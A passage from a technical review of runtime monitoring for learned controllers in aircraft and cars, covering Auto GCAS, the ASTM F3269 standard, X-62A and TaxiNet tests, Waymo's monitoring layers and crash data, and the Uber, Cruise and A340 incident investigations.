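Another option is to compare crash rates before and after the system was introduced. Fabara (2012) reports 34 such F-16 crashes and 24 deaths in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 crashes a year. The system has since averaged about one save a year. The difference might come from less flying, aircraft without the system, a strict definition of a save, or crashes that the system missed. To separate these explanations, analysts would need to know how many hours were flown with the system and how many crashes still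 occurred.

A lack of data on flying hours had already delayed the programme once. The system was fully functional in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted it because of data about how often disoriented pilots hit the ground. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the earlier study lacked the flying hours needed to calculate crash rates, and he obtained them. The corrected figures showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred when pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, and the Air Force then approved the system.

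The system was originally forecast to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of the F-16. It has already saved more than 10 lives and nearly 14 aircraft. The F-35 has also carried it since 2019. The US Navy plans to add it to two more types of aircraft (Aviation Week, 2026), and Israel plans to fit it to its F-16s.

Auto GCAS is conventional software, and its task suits a monitor unusually well. Terrain is fixed and mapped, satellite navigation gives the aircraft's position, and there is nearly always room to climb. The monitor also shares few weaknesses with the pilot, because the map and navigation still work when the pilot blacks out. A car's monitor has to detect obstacles such as lorries, which are not on any map, and glare often affects its sensors as well as the controller's.

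### The standard for runtime assurance

Engineers have tried to turn this experience into a general method for components that they cannot certify in the usual way. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog trace their research from collision avoidance on fighters to small drones and light aircraft. ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, issued the first edition of F3269 in 2017. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), uses ground collision avoidance as its first worked example.

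The standard describes five parts:

- The complex function does the main job but lacks the usual evidence of safety. It may be a neural network, or a bought-in component whose source code is unavailable.
- The input manager checks incoming data, for example by comparing independent measurements with a known model of how the aircraft behaves.
- The safety monitor decides whether the complex function, or the aircraft as a whole, is behaving acceptably.
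- The switch passes on one set of commands, either from the complex function or from a recovery function.
- The recovery function keeps the aircraft safe, for example by landing it or returning it to level flight.

Everything except the complex function has to be "assured", which means there is enough evidence that engineers developed it with the required rigour. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard's second edition, explains how much rigour is required. Designers first work out the assurance level that the complex function would have needed by itself. The parts around it must then meet that level, however good the complex function is. If a failure of the complex function could be catastrophic, the monitor and fallback need level A, the strictest.

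The standard also uses the word "coverage", but to mean a set of operating conditions rather than a share of hazards. Designers list the conditions in which the complex function is meant to work, such as a range of speeds. For each condition, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can then keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must add it or forbid the complex function to operate in that condition. For example, a drone whose only recovery function is a parachute must not fly too low for the parachute to open in time.

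A monitor has to trigger recovery before the aircraft reaches its real limits. Under the 2017 edition of the ASTM standard, designers were to add up the time needed to read the sensors, decide, start the recovery and complete it, and then set the trigger early enough to allow for the total. Manufacturers were also to minimise false triggers, because these undermine users' confidence and make operations less efficient. The 2017 text appears in a marked-up comparison, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021).

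### Whether the monitor can replace certification

The 2021 edition describes runtime assurance as an alternative or a complement to ordinary certification of the complex function. The 2017 edition went further and assumed that nobody would certify it, but still told manufacturers to design, test and validate it so that it performs as intended. That edition also noted that repeated recoveries in one flight may be a sign that the function does not perform as intended. A monitor could thus replace the formal evidence about the controller, but manufacturers would still have to train the controller well enough to finish its flights.

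The monitor must meet a much stricter requirement when the controller is less reliable. Suppose an aircraft may have at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and its learned controller creates one hazard per 1,000 hours. The monitor and fallback together may then miss at most one hazard in a million. If the controller created only one hazard per 100,000 hours, they could miss one in 10,000. But by the rule of three, the manufacturer would need 300,000 hours of testing without a hazard to support that rate.

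The controller may still receive some credit toward certification. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work on autopilots for light aircraft, which concluded that the complex function need not be treated entirely as a black box. Manufacturers could then use whatever development evidence they have, so training and monitoring would complement each other in the certification case as well as in operation.

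A stated aim of the 2021 edition is to let manufacturers update the complex function after certification with as little new approval as possible. This is useful for developers who often retrain a network. But it is close to measuring coverage only once, a shortcut that Terrosi and colleagues criticised.

The manufacturer has to test each new version of the controller together with the monitor, unless the monitor and fallback work in every state that any controller could bring about. Auto GCAS nearly meets this condition for terrain, since it only needs the aircraft's position and motion.

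Learned perception is harder to fit into the standard. The monitor is not allowed to use unassured data directly, so a network's report that the runway is clear must first pass through the input manager. The input manager can reject a position that jumps by 50 metres in a tenth of a second, but it has no such check for an object the network never reported. Jackson and colleagues found the same weakness in Simplex for cars.

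### Tests with learned components in the air and on the ground

The standard's examples include learned controllers. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an autopilot that continues to learn in flight. A recovery function takes over if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the human pilot can also disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. In another example, an experimental aircraft used a neural network to learn how its real behaviour differed from its designers' model, and a human safety pilot served as the recovery function for anything unexpected.

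The best-known test aircraft for such work is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that experimental software can fly with a pilot on board. In 2022 and 2023, the US military's research agency, DARPA, had machine-learning agents fly it, including in dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to switch the agents off during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, and certifying each version at that pace would be hard.

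In a later test, Lockheed Martin (2026) had an AI agent steer the X-62A into position to intercept a real T-38 jet. Earlier tests had given the agents simulated data about their targets, but this one used live data from a sensor pod. The company completed the integration and ground tests in three months, according to AIN. These flights show that learned controllers can handle a fighter in demanding manoeuvres, but there were far too few of them to estimate a failure rate.

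Singletary and colleagues tested a monitor called Guardrails on the same aircraft in September 2024, but with a human pilot as the controller. Guardrails builds on control barrier functions. It continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees, to see how close the aircraft is to a state from which that manoeuvre would no longer be safe. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

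$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}$$

λ is 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit, which gives the pilot full control, and it rises towards 1 as the aircraft approaches a limit. If the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second towards a forbidden area, the backup commands 10 degrees per second away from it, and λ is 0.8, the weighted commands cancel out and the aircraft does not roll. Unlike the Simplex switch, blending leaves the pilot some control for as long as possible.

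The tests set limits on altitude, g-forces and where the aircraft could fly. The pilot deliberately tried to break them, for example by repeatedly rolling towards the forbidden area. Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights. In the g-force test, the aircraft exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of 1 g because it responded to commands with a short delay. Designers would normally add a margin to allow for this delay. Fourteen successes support only the claim that the system fails in fewer than about one test in five. A pilot who is trying to break the limits tests a monitor hard, but a learned controller might fail in ways that a human would not think to try.

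Boeing's TaxiNet is a learned component for taxiing that uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. A conventional steering program uses these estimates to follow the line. In 2020 Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace and colleagues, some of them at Boeing, demonstrated a taxiing network inside a design based on the 2017 edition of F3269. Several different kinds of monitor checked the system, and it stayed safe even though the network had defects.

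Taxiing is an easier case than flying because the aircraft can stop. At 5 metres per second, with gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared, it stops in about 6 metres. It is harder to detect that the network has misjudged the aircraft's position. A monitor that uses the network's position estimate will not detect the error, even as the aircraft drifts off the runway, so at least one monitor needs another source of position data, such as satellite navigation.

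The monitor itself can also be learned. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a six-rotor drone that had a conventional autopilot and had to stay inside a box of permitted airspace. The fallback was to turn off the rotors and open a parachute, which ended the flight. Without a monitor, the drone left the box in about a quarter of flights in random winds.

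A rule that opens the parachute at a set distance from the edge ignores the drone's direction. A drone 5 metres from the edge and flying parallel to it may be safer than one 20 metres away and heading straight for it. Lazarus and colleagues trained a switching rule that also used the drone's velocity and the wind. The rule lost 1 point if the drone left the box and α points if it opened the parachute. If the chance of leaving the box is p, flying on loses p points on average, so the rule should open the parachute roughly when p is greater than α. A higher α therefore means fewer needless landings but more escapes.

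At first the learning failed because the rule opened the parachute in every flight, which left no completed flights to learn from. The researchers solved this by starting from flights recorded with the distance rule. The learned rule then consistently kept the drone inside the box more often than the distance rule did for the same rate of parachute use. The researchers used a weighted sum of a few measurements rather than a neural network so that engineers could inspect the result. However, they tested only one simple route in simulation. To use the rule under F3269, a manufacturer would also have to assure it as part of the safety monitor.

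### What aviation authorities ask for

When ASTM wrote the 2021 edition, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. European and American authorities have since set out their approaches to machine learning, which differ in how much weight they give to training and monitoring.

EASA, the European regulator, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. Its main requirement for training is "learning assurance", which means that developers must define the operational domain, show that their data represent it, keep separate data for testing, and verify that the trained network performs well on inputs not used in training. The paper covers networks that stop learning before they enter service. EASA also asks for monitoring in operation, to check that inputs are within the operational domain and outputs are within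 acceptable limits. Where developers cannot explain or verify a network well enough, EASA expects further protection, such as a backup system. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on turning this approach into formal specifications.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a less detailed roadmap in 2024. It separates systems that are fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and proposes starting with fixed systems in lower-risk uses to build up experience. On monitoring, the FAA's closest link to F3269 is through Mike Vukas, a software specialist at the agency who contributed the example of the learning autopilot. The example illustrates a design but does not amount to FAA approval.

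The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have drafted a joint aviation standard on machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It mainly covers development: specifying the network's task and operational domain, managing the training data, training and verifying the model, and then checking that it still behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer. A monitor is part of the system around the network, and developers can certify it by existing methods if it is conventional software.

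An applicant who follows EASA's approach therefore needs evidence about training even if the aircraft has a good monitor. Designers can use F3269 for controllers that cannot meet such requirements, but only if they can build a dependable monitor and fallback for every condition in which the controller operates.

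## Runtime monitoring in automated driving and fleet crash data

Monitoring a driverless car is harder than keeping a fighter jet from hitting the ground, and often nobody on board can take over, so developers use several kinds of monitor at once. Most of the evidence from real roads is about Waymo, which has driven much farther without human drivers than its American competitors and publishes its mileage and crashes.

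### Layers of monitoring in a car

The most basic monitors check the equipment. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) describes a parcel-delivery prototype whose software measured the sharpness of each camera image and rejected blurred ones. This check can detect a dirty lens, but it might accept the glare image in the lorry example, because the rest of the picture could still be sharp. Waymo's 2021 safety report describes a second computer that runs in the background and stops the car if the main one fails.

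Other checks keep the car inside its operational domain. Waymo accepts trips only within set service areas and can suspend service when conditions change, as it did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes another monitor, a separate onboard layer that checks every path the main network proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. This resembles the Simplex architecture, except that Waymo's layer is partly learned. Nobody could claim that a partly learned monitor is perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, so its value depends on its coverage, and Waymo gives no figure for that.

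It is also unclear how independent the validation layer is from the planner. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model that plans the car's path also produces the list of nearby objects and "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on that list, neither it nor the planner would detect a lorry missing from the list.

Mobileye, the company behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, puts more weight on independence. It builds one perception system from cameras and another from radar and lidar, and intends each to be good enough to drive the car alone. In a safety architecture published in 2024, a primary component proposes an answer, a guardian checks it, and a fallback supplies another answer if the guardian rejects the first. The result can be wrong only if at least two of the three fail. If each fails independently in one situation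 in 1,000, this happens in about three situations in a million. The true figure would be higher if the components failed on the same difficult scenes.

In Tesla's customer cars, the driver is the main monitor, and a cabin camera checks whether the driver is watching the road. A single network turns images from the outside cameras into driving commands. The cars' automatic emergency braking uses the same outside cameras, so glare could make the network and the braking system fail at the same time. US regulators have investigated Tesla crashes in poor visibility.

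Companies also look for errors across their whole fleets. Waymo's Critic, a learned model, reviews recordings of drives and flags poor driving. Waymo then generates better responses to the flagged situations, retrains the controller on them and tests the result in simulation. It deploys the new version only after a safety review.

Waymo's Critic, controller and simulator all derive from the same large model, so they may share its blind spots. Waymo itself writes that without a good Critic, the controller risks "grading its own homework". The Critic both selects the failures for retraining and verifies the repairs, so failures it cannot recognise could survive every round, as in the experiments on repairing a controller from its monitor's alarms. Passenger feedback and engineers' reviews, which Waymo also uses, can catch some of these failures.

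### Remote assistance

When a robotaxi cannot resolve a situation, it can contact a person. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, according to its *Advice not control the role of remote assistance*. The staff give information and advice but do not steer. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped vehicle. Tesla told Senator Edward Markey that its remote workers occasionally drive its taxis at up to 10 mph as a last resort, according to the technology site TechYes.

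Remote staff could not prevent the lorry crash in 1.9 seconds. They mainly help cars that have already stopped or slowed down, and the car may have to check their advice. Aurora, which makes driverless lorries, told Senator Markey's office that its vehicles act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. All seven companies that Markey questioned claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

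The San Francisco power cut also showed that a staff large enough for scattered problems can be too small when one event affects many cars. Waymo's taxis treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. They passed more than 7,000 dead lights on the Saturday of the outage, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a surge of requests created a backlog, so some cars waited for an answer and added to the congestion. If a tenth of a 3,000-car fleet sends requests at the same moment, 300 requests reach 70 people. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, adds that some taxis were blocking others, which is hard to fix if staff treat each car separately.

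Waymo responded by giving its controller information about power cuts so that it could cross such junctions more decisively, which would reduce the load on the fallback.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) presents a design from Clausthal University of Technology in Germany that combines most of these layers. It adds two monitors to a car's perception system and connects the car to a remote control centre.

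The function monitor compares several perception networks that use different sensors:

1. It calculates a safe zone around the car from the speed, steering angle, braking distance and size of the car.
2. Each network lists the objects it has detected, with their type, position and size. The monitor ignores objects outside the safe zone, because disagreements about distant objects would cause needless alarms.
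3. It compares the remaining objects. If the lists differ by more than limits that engineers set in a hazard analysis, it raises an alarm.
4. A voting component then excludes any network that disagrees with the majority, and the car combines the outputs of the others.

The function monitor cannot detect an error that all the networks share. The anomaly monitor therefore looks for scenes unlike the training data, using an autoencoder or a similar network. When it finds one, the system switches from the learned networks to a simpler program that clusters lidar points and classifies each cluster by shape, treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. The car can then keep driving with restrictions or come to a controlled stop.

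If the car cannot resolve the problem, responsibility passes to the remote operator, who has live camera and lidar data. The operator can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send someone to it. Responsibility returns to the car only when the operator confirms that the problem is over.

Each alarm also starts a recording for later training. The sensors in this project produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre, so the alarms help engineers find the useful data.

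Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the function monitor detected the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. With only two networks, there was no majority, so the monitor could not identify which was wrong.

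In the other test, a person lay in the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, the car stopped, and the researchers retrained the perception network on the recording. On the next run, the network recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor raised no alarm and triggered no emergency stop.

Aslam and colleagues rightly describe this as the system learning from experience, but it also moves the protection from the monitor to the controller. The car now depends on its network to recognise people lying down and on its planner to brake for them. If the network misses someone lying in a different position, the monitor may no longer flag the scene as unusual. Developers could reduce this risk by testing the retrained network on many people in many positions before letting the monitor treat such scenes as normal.

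The tests were demonstrations and did not measure detection or false-alarm rates. The researchers tested each monitor separately and have not yet validated the switch to the simpler program.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles (about 437 million km) without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers, regardless of fault. The last column gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, which are based on the number of Waymo crashes implied by these figures and treat the human rate as exact.

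| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically clear comparison.

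The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles and excludes motorways, and Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. For injuries, Waymo assumes that 32% of human crashes go unreported, which raises the human rate by about 47%. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury and airbag comparisons do not use the correction.

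Waymo's advantage varies a lot by type of crash. Its taxis had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 expected from the benchmark. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 2 involving no other road user instead of 72. The smallest reduction was in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in the benchmark.

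In most front-to-rear crashes involving a driverless car, another vehicle hits it from behind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers such crashes from 2021 to 2024 across all operators that file federal reports. In the more serious ones, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead, while for human drivers the ratio is one to one.

Many of these crashes are presumably the other driver's fault, but a monitor that brakes needlessly would also cause crashes like these. Jang looked for signs of unusual behaviour and found that driverless cars were stationary at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is weak reassurance, because a car hit while braking hard is still moving and so isn't counted as stationary.

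### Checks and criticisms

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction is 68%, with a statistical uncertainty range of roughly 60 to 76%.

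The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. In Waymo's own data, the reduction in injuries was largest in San Francisco, at 90%, and smaller in Phoenix and Los Angeles. The two comparisons cover different crashes and periods. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the small difference in San Francisco may be due to inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. If people there rarely report minor crashes, the human rate would look lower than it is.

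Empty cars also complicate comparisons of injury rates. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with nobody in the driverless car. Among crashes above a set level of severity, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, so empty cars cannot explain most of its advantage.

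Jang also warns against using towing as a measure of severity. Operators tow driverless cars that cannot resume driving by themselves, even after light damage. In the federal reports, only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes and only the other vehicle in 159, although the driverless car is more often the stationary vehicle. Jang's method has weaknesses too, because it relied on a language model to classify crashes from the operators' descriptions, which often left out police involvement.

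The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and many old cars without modern safety features, so beating it does not show that Waymo's taxis are safer than an attentive driver in a new car. An insurance study that Waymo cites partly addresses this by comparing the taxis with human drivers in recent models. Over 25 million miles, injury claims were 90% lower for the taxis than for those drivers, close to the 92% reduction against all human drivers.

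The studies also depend on Waymo choosing to publish its mileage. Other companies do not publish theirs, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. It concluded that federal data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

### Separating the controller from the monitor

All these comparisons measure the accident rate A of the whole vehicle. As in the simple model, a good controller with no monitor can have the same accident rate as a poor controller with an excellent monitor, so nobody can tell from Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles how much its monitor contributes.

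If Waymo's crash rate fell after a software update, nobody outside the company could tell what caused the drop, because Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions. A new version may also change the controller, the validation layer and the instructions to remote staff together.

For each of the monitor's interventions, it would help if the company logged the path that the validation layer rejected, the path the car took instead, the sensor data and the software versions. Engineers could then simulate the same scene with the layer switched off. The controller would have to keep running in the simulation, because it might have corrected its own mistake a tenth of a second later. The other vehicles would also have to react to the car, as they do in the simulations Waymo uses for training.

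Suppose the layer intervenes 500 times in a million miles, and in simulation six of those cases would have ended in an injury crash without it. If 0.67 crashes still happen, and all of them began with an error by the controller, coverage is 6/6.67, or about 90%. The engineers would also need to simulate the actual crashes without the layer, to find any that its braking caused. Terrosi and colleagues' replay experiment measured coverage in a similar way, but false alarms in it could not cause a crash.

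To find out how an update improved safety, engineers could simulate all four combinations of the old and new controllers and validation layers in the same scenarios. They could then compare the four crash rates to see how much each change contributed and whether the new controller had made the validation layer less useful. The results would depend on the simulator's accuracy, so engineers would have to check its predictions against real drives.

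These records should also include remote assistance. If remote staff often resolve situations that would otherwise become dangerous, some of the safety measured in the crash data is due to them. But companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often remote staff intervene, which he called a "stunning lack of transparency".

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

The industry's long-running disagreement about sensors is partly about which of the two ways to make a learned controller safer. Tesla relies on cameras and tries to make the network that interprets their images accurate enough. Waymo and Mobileye add lidar and radar so that the car can still perceive its surroundings when one type of sensor performs poorly.

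Tesla argues that camera images must contain enough information for driving, because people drive using their eyes. On this view, the hard part is interpreting the images, which more data and better networks will improve. Cameras are also cheap, so Tesla can put them on every car it sells and collect training data from millions of vehicles. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that to deal with glare, the network uses raw light measurements from the camera sensor, which keep detail that ordinary image processing loses.

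Musk also argued in 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because the software has to choose between sensors when they disagree. Combining sensors does involve a trade-off between missed obstacles and false alarms. Suppose a camera system and a radar system each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and each report one imaginary obstacle per 1,000 km, and their errors are independent. A car that brakes when either system reports an obstacle misses one in a million, but it brakes needlessly twice as often as with one system. If it brakes only when both agree, false alarms almost disappear, but it misses twice as many obstacles.

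But the disagreement between sensors is also useful, because with only one kind of sensor the same error would produce no warning. Designers can reduce the conflict by adding a third source, as in a majority vote, or by training a network to weight the sensors according to conditions.

Waymo argues that each sensor does something the others cannot. Lidar measures shape and distance precisely, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The company also doubts that better networks alone will be enough. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, argues that even the largest AI models hallucinate and that single end-to-end systems add risk.

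Extra sensors do not necessarily provide an independent monitor. Waymo's main network combines camera, lidar and radar data, which makes the controller err less often, but a flaw in that network could still make it miss an object that all three sensors had detected. Mobileye's separate systems avoid this weakness, but each has less information than a combined network would.

Waymo writes that its 200 million miles of driving clearly show the need for several kinds of sensor. Its crash data show that a car with cameras, lidar and radar can be much safer than human drivers, but they do not show how the same car would have done with cameras alone. Crash figures from Tesla's customer cars do not show whether cameras alone are enough either, because a human driver also catches some of the errors. A fairer test would be to retrain one company's controller without lidar and radar and compare both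 versions on the same recorded and simulated scenes, especially in glare and fog.

### How the standards treat the two routes

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of car electronics, covers faults such as a broken chip or a programming error. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Engineers may split a requirement between two components, a step called decomposition. For example, a level D requirement can become two level B requirements, or one at level D and one that needs only ordinary quality management.

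The second kind of split suits a learned controller with a monitor, since engineers can develop the monitor to level D and the controller to a much lower level. But the two components must be sufficiently independent, and each must meet the original safety requirement by itself, so a monitor that handles only some of the hazards does not qualify. The levels describe how carefully engineers develop a component, not how often it fails, so the split does not justify multiplying the two components' failure rates.

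Glare can blind a camera that has no fault. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, where a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Developers following the standard identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk from the known ones and search for unknown ones. They can improve the sensors or the algorithm, restrict the operational domain, or add a monitor and fallback. The standard does not rank these options, but developers have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable whichever they choose.

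UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, focuses on the safety case, a structured argument that a product is safe enough. It requires safety performance indicators, which Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. Each indicator is tied to a particular claim in the safety case and compares a measurement with a threshold. For example, if the claim is that the validation layer rejects at most one path per 10,000 miles, and the fleet's records show three, the claim is false and the company has to respond.

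Crashes are lagging indicators because they reveal a problem only after it has caused harm. UL 4600 requires companies to use leading indicators too, such as unexpected activations of a fallback. The monitor's alarms therefore provide evidence about the controller in addition to protecting the car. A company can respond by lowering speeds, closing some areas to its cars, grounding the fleet, or retraining the controller.

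An indicator that stays within its threshold is weaker evidence about a claim than one that crosses it. Ratiu and colleagues point out that the claim can still be false. They propose additional indicators to test the first set. One would flag any serious incident that no lower-level indicator had preceded, which would mean that the early warnings had failed.

United Nations regulations apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries, but not in the United States. Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop, unless there is an emergency or a severe failure. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers systems that the driver must supervise, and requires the car to check that the driver is paying attention.

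A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving in general, including driverless taxis. A UN working group approved a draft in January 2026, and the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations was due to vote on it that June. Manufacturers would have to present a safety case, pass audits and road tests, and report on how their vehicles perform in service. The draft does not prescribe particular sensors or monitors.

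## Accident and defect investigations where monitoring was at issue

A fleet's crash rate depends on both how often the controller errs and how often the monitor catches those errors. An investigation of a single crash can often separate the two, because the vehicle's recordings usually show what the controller detected, when an alarm went off and what the fallback did next.

Investigations are good evidence of how a controller, monitor or fallback fails, but poor evidence of how often. Their files seldom include the accidents that monitors averted, and rarely record how far similar vehicles drove without trouble. If one monitor averts 99 hazards in 100 and another averts 90 in 100, investigators see only the crashes that each monitor missed, and in those crashes both have a coverage of zero.

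A monitored vehicle usually crashes only if the controller creates a hazard and the monitor or fallback then fails to avert it, so correcting either failure might have prevented the crash.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, with the car travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres per second). It classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that the system restarted its tracking each time it reclassified her, and so did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. The controller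 therefore detected her in good time but failed to predict where she would go.

Uber's system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before it happened. By then it could not avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe. It also waited a second to check that the hazard was real, to guard against false alarms. It alerted the test driver about 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. With the brakes assumed in the lorry example, which respond in 0.3 seconds, hard braking from the 1.2-second mark would have cut the impact speed to about 25 mph.

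The test driver was the main monitor. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down from about 6 seconds before the crash until about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this conclusion, because the car was more than 100 metres away when the system first detected the pedestrian and could have stopped in about 34 metres, which left more than three seconds to start braking. The average takeover time in the experiments described earlier was 2.72 seconds.

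The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had switched both off during automated driving. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber officials said that the Volvo's braking was designed for a human driver and was incompatible with their system at the time. *Blind Spot* adds that Uber's developers had disabled their own system's emergency steering and braking because these behaved erratically. Uber therefore relied on one person to respond in an emergency. Less than five months earlier, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB found that Uber could have checked recordings of its drivers' behaviour but rarely did.

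A better controller might also have prevented the death. Uber told the NTSB that its newer software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. This is the company's estimate for a scenario it had already studied closely, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

The NTSB focused mainly on monitoring. It reasoned that everyone expects an experimental controller to fail, so the danger to the public depends on the safeguards around it. After the crash, Uber improved both the software and these safeguards. It made the Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving, brought back the second operator, and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

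### The Cruise taxi in San Francisco

The fallback did almost nothing in Tempe, but in San Francisco, on 2 October 2023, a fallback made a pedestrian's injuries worse. A human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull out of traffic. The taxi moved towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

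A human driver's collision led to the first impact. The Cruise taxi then dragged a woman because its collision detector detected the crash but not that she was under the car. The taxi would not have dragged her if it had stayed where it was. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

Pulling over is often a sensible fallback, but a car needs to know what is around and underneath it before it moves. It is most likely to be wrong about that just after a crash. A fallback that depends on perception can therefore fail for the same reasons as the controller it replaces. Coverage would also not capture this kind of harm, because the fallback started after the accident.

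### An ignored warning and a needless reset

Two aircraft incidents, neither involving a learned controller, show how hard it is to decide when to act on a monitor's alarm. Littlewood and Rushby based their warning about badly chosen monitored properties on these incidents.

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines, although there was plenty of fuel on board. Two computers on the A340 control the pumps that move fuel between tanks. They compare their condition, and the healthier one sends the commands. Both had known faults that day but still met the minimum requirements for flight. The one ranked healthier calculated the right commands but could no longer transmit them to the pumps, so the tanks feeding two of the engines ran dry. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

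A separate device monitored the fuel levels and correctly warned that they were too low. The computer that passes warnings to the crew discarded this one because it was designed to do so unless both pumping computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working pumping computer has data from more sensors and can estimate fuel levels better.

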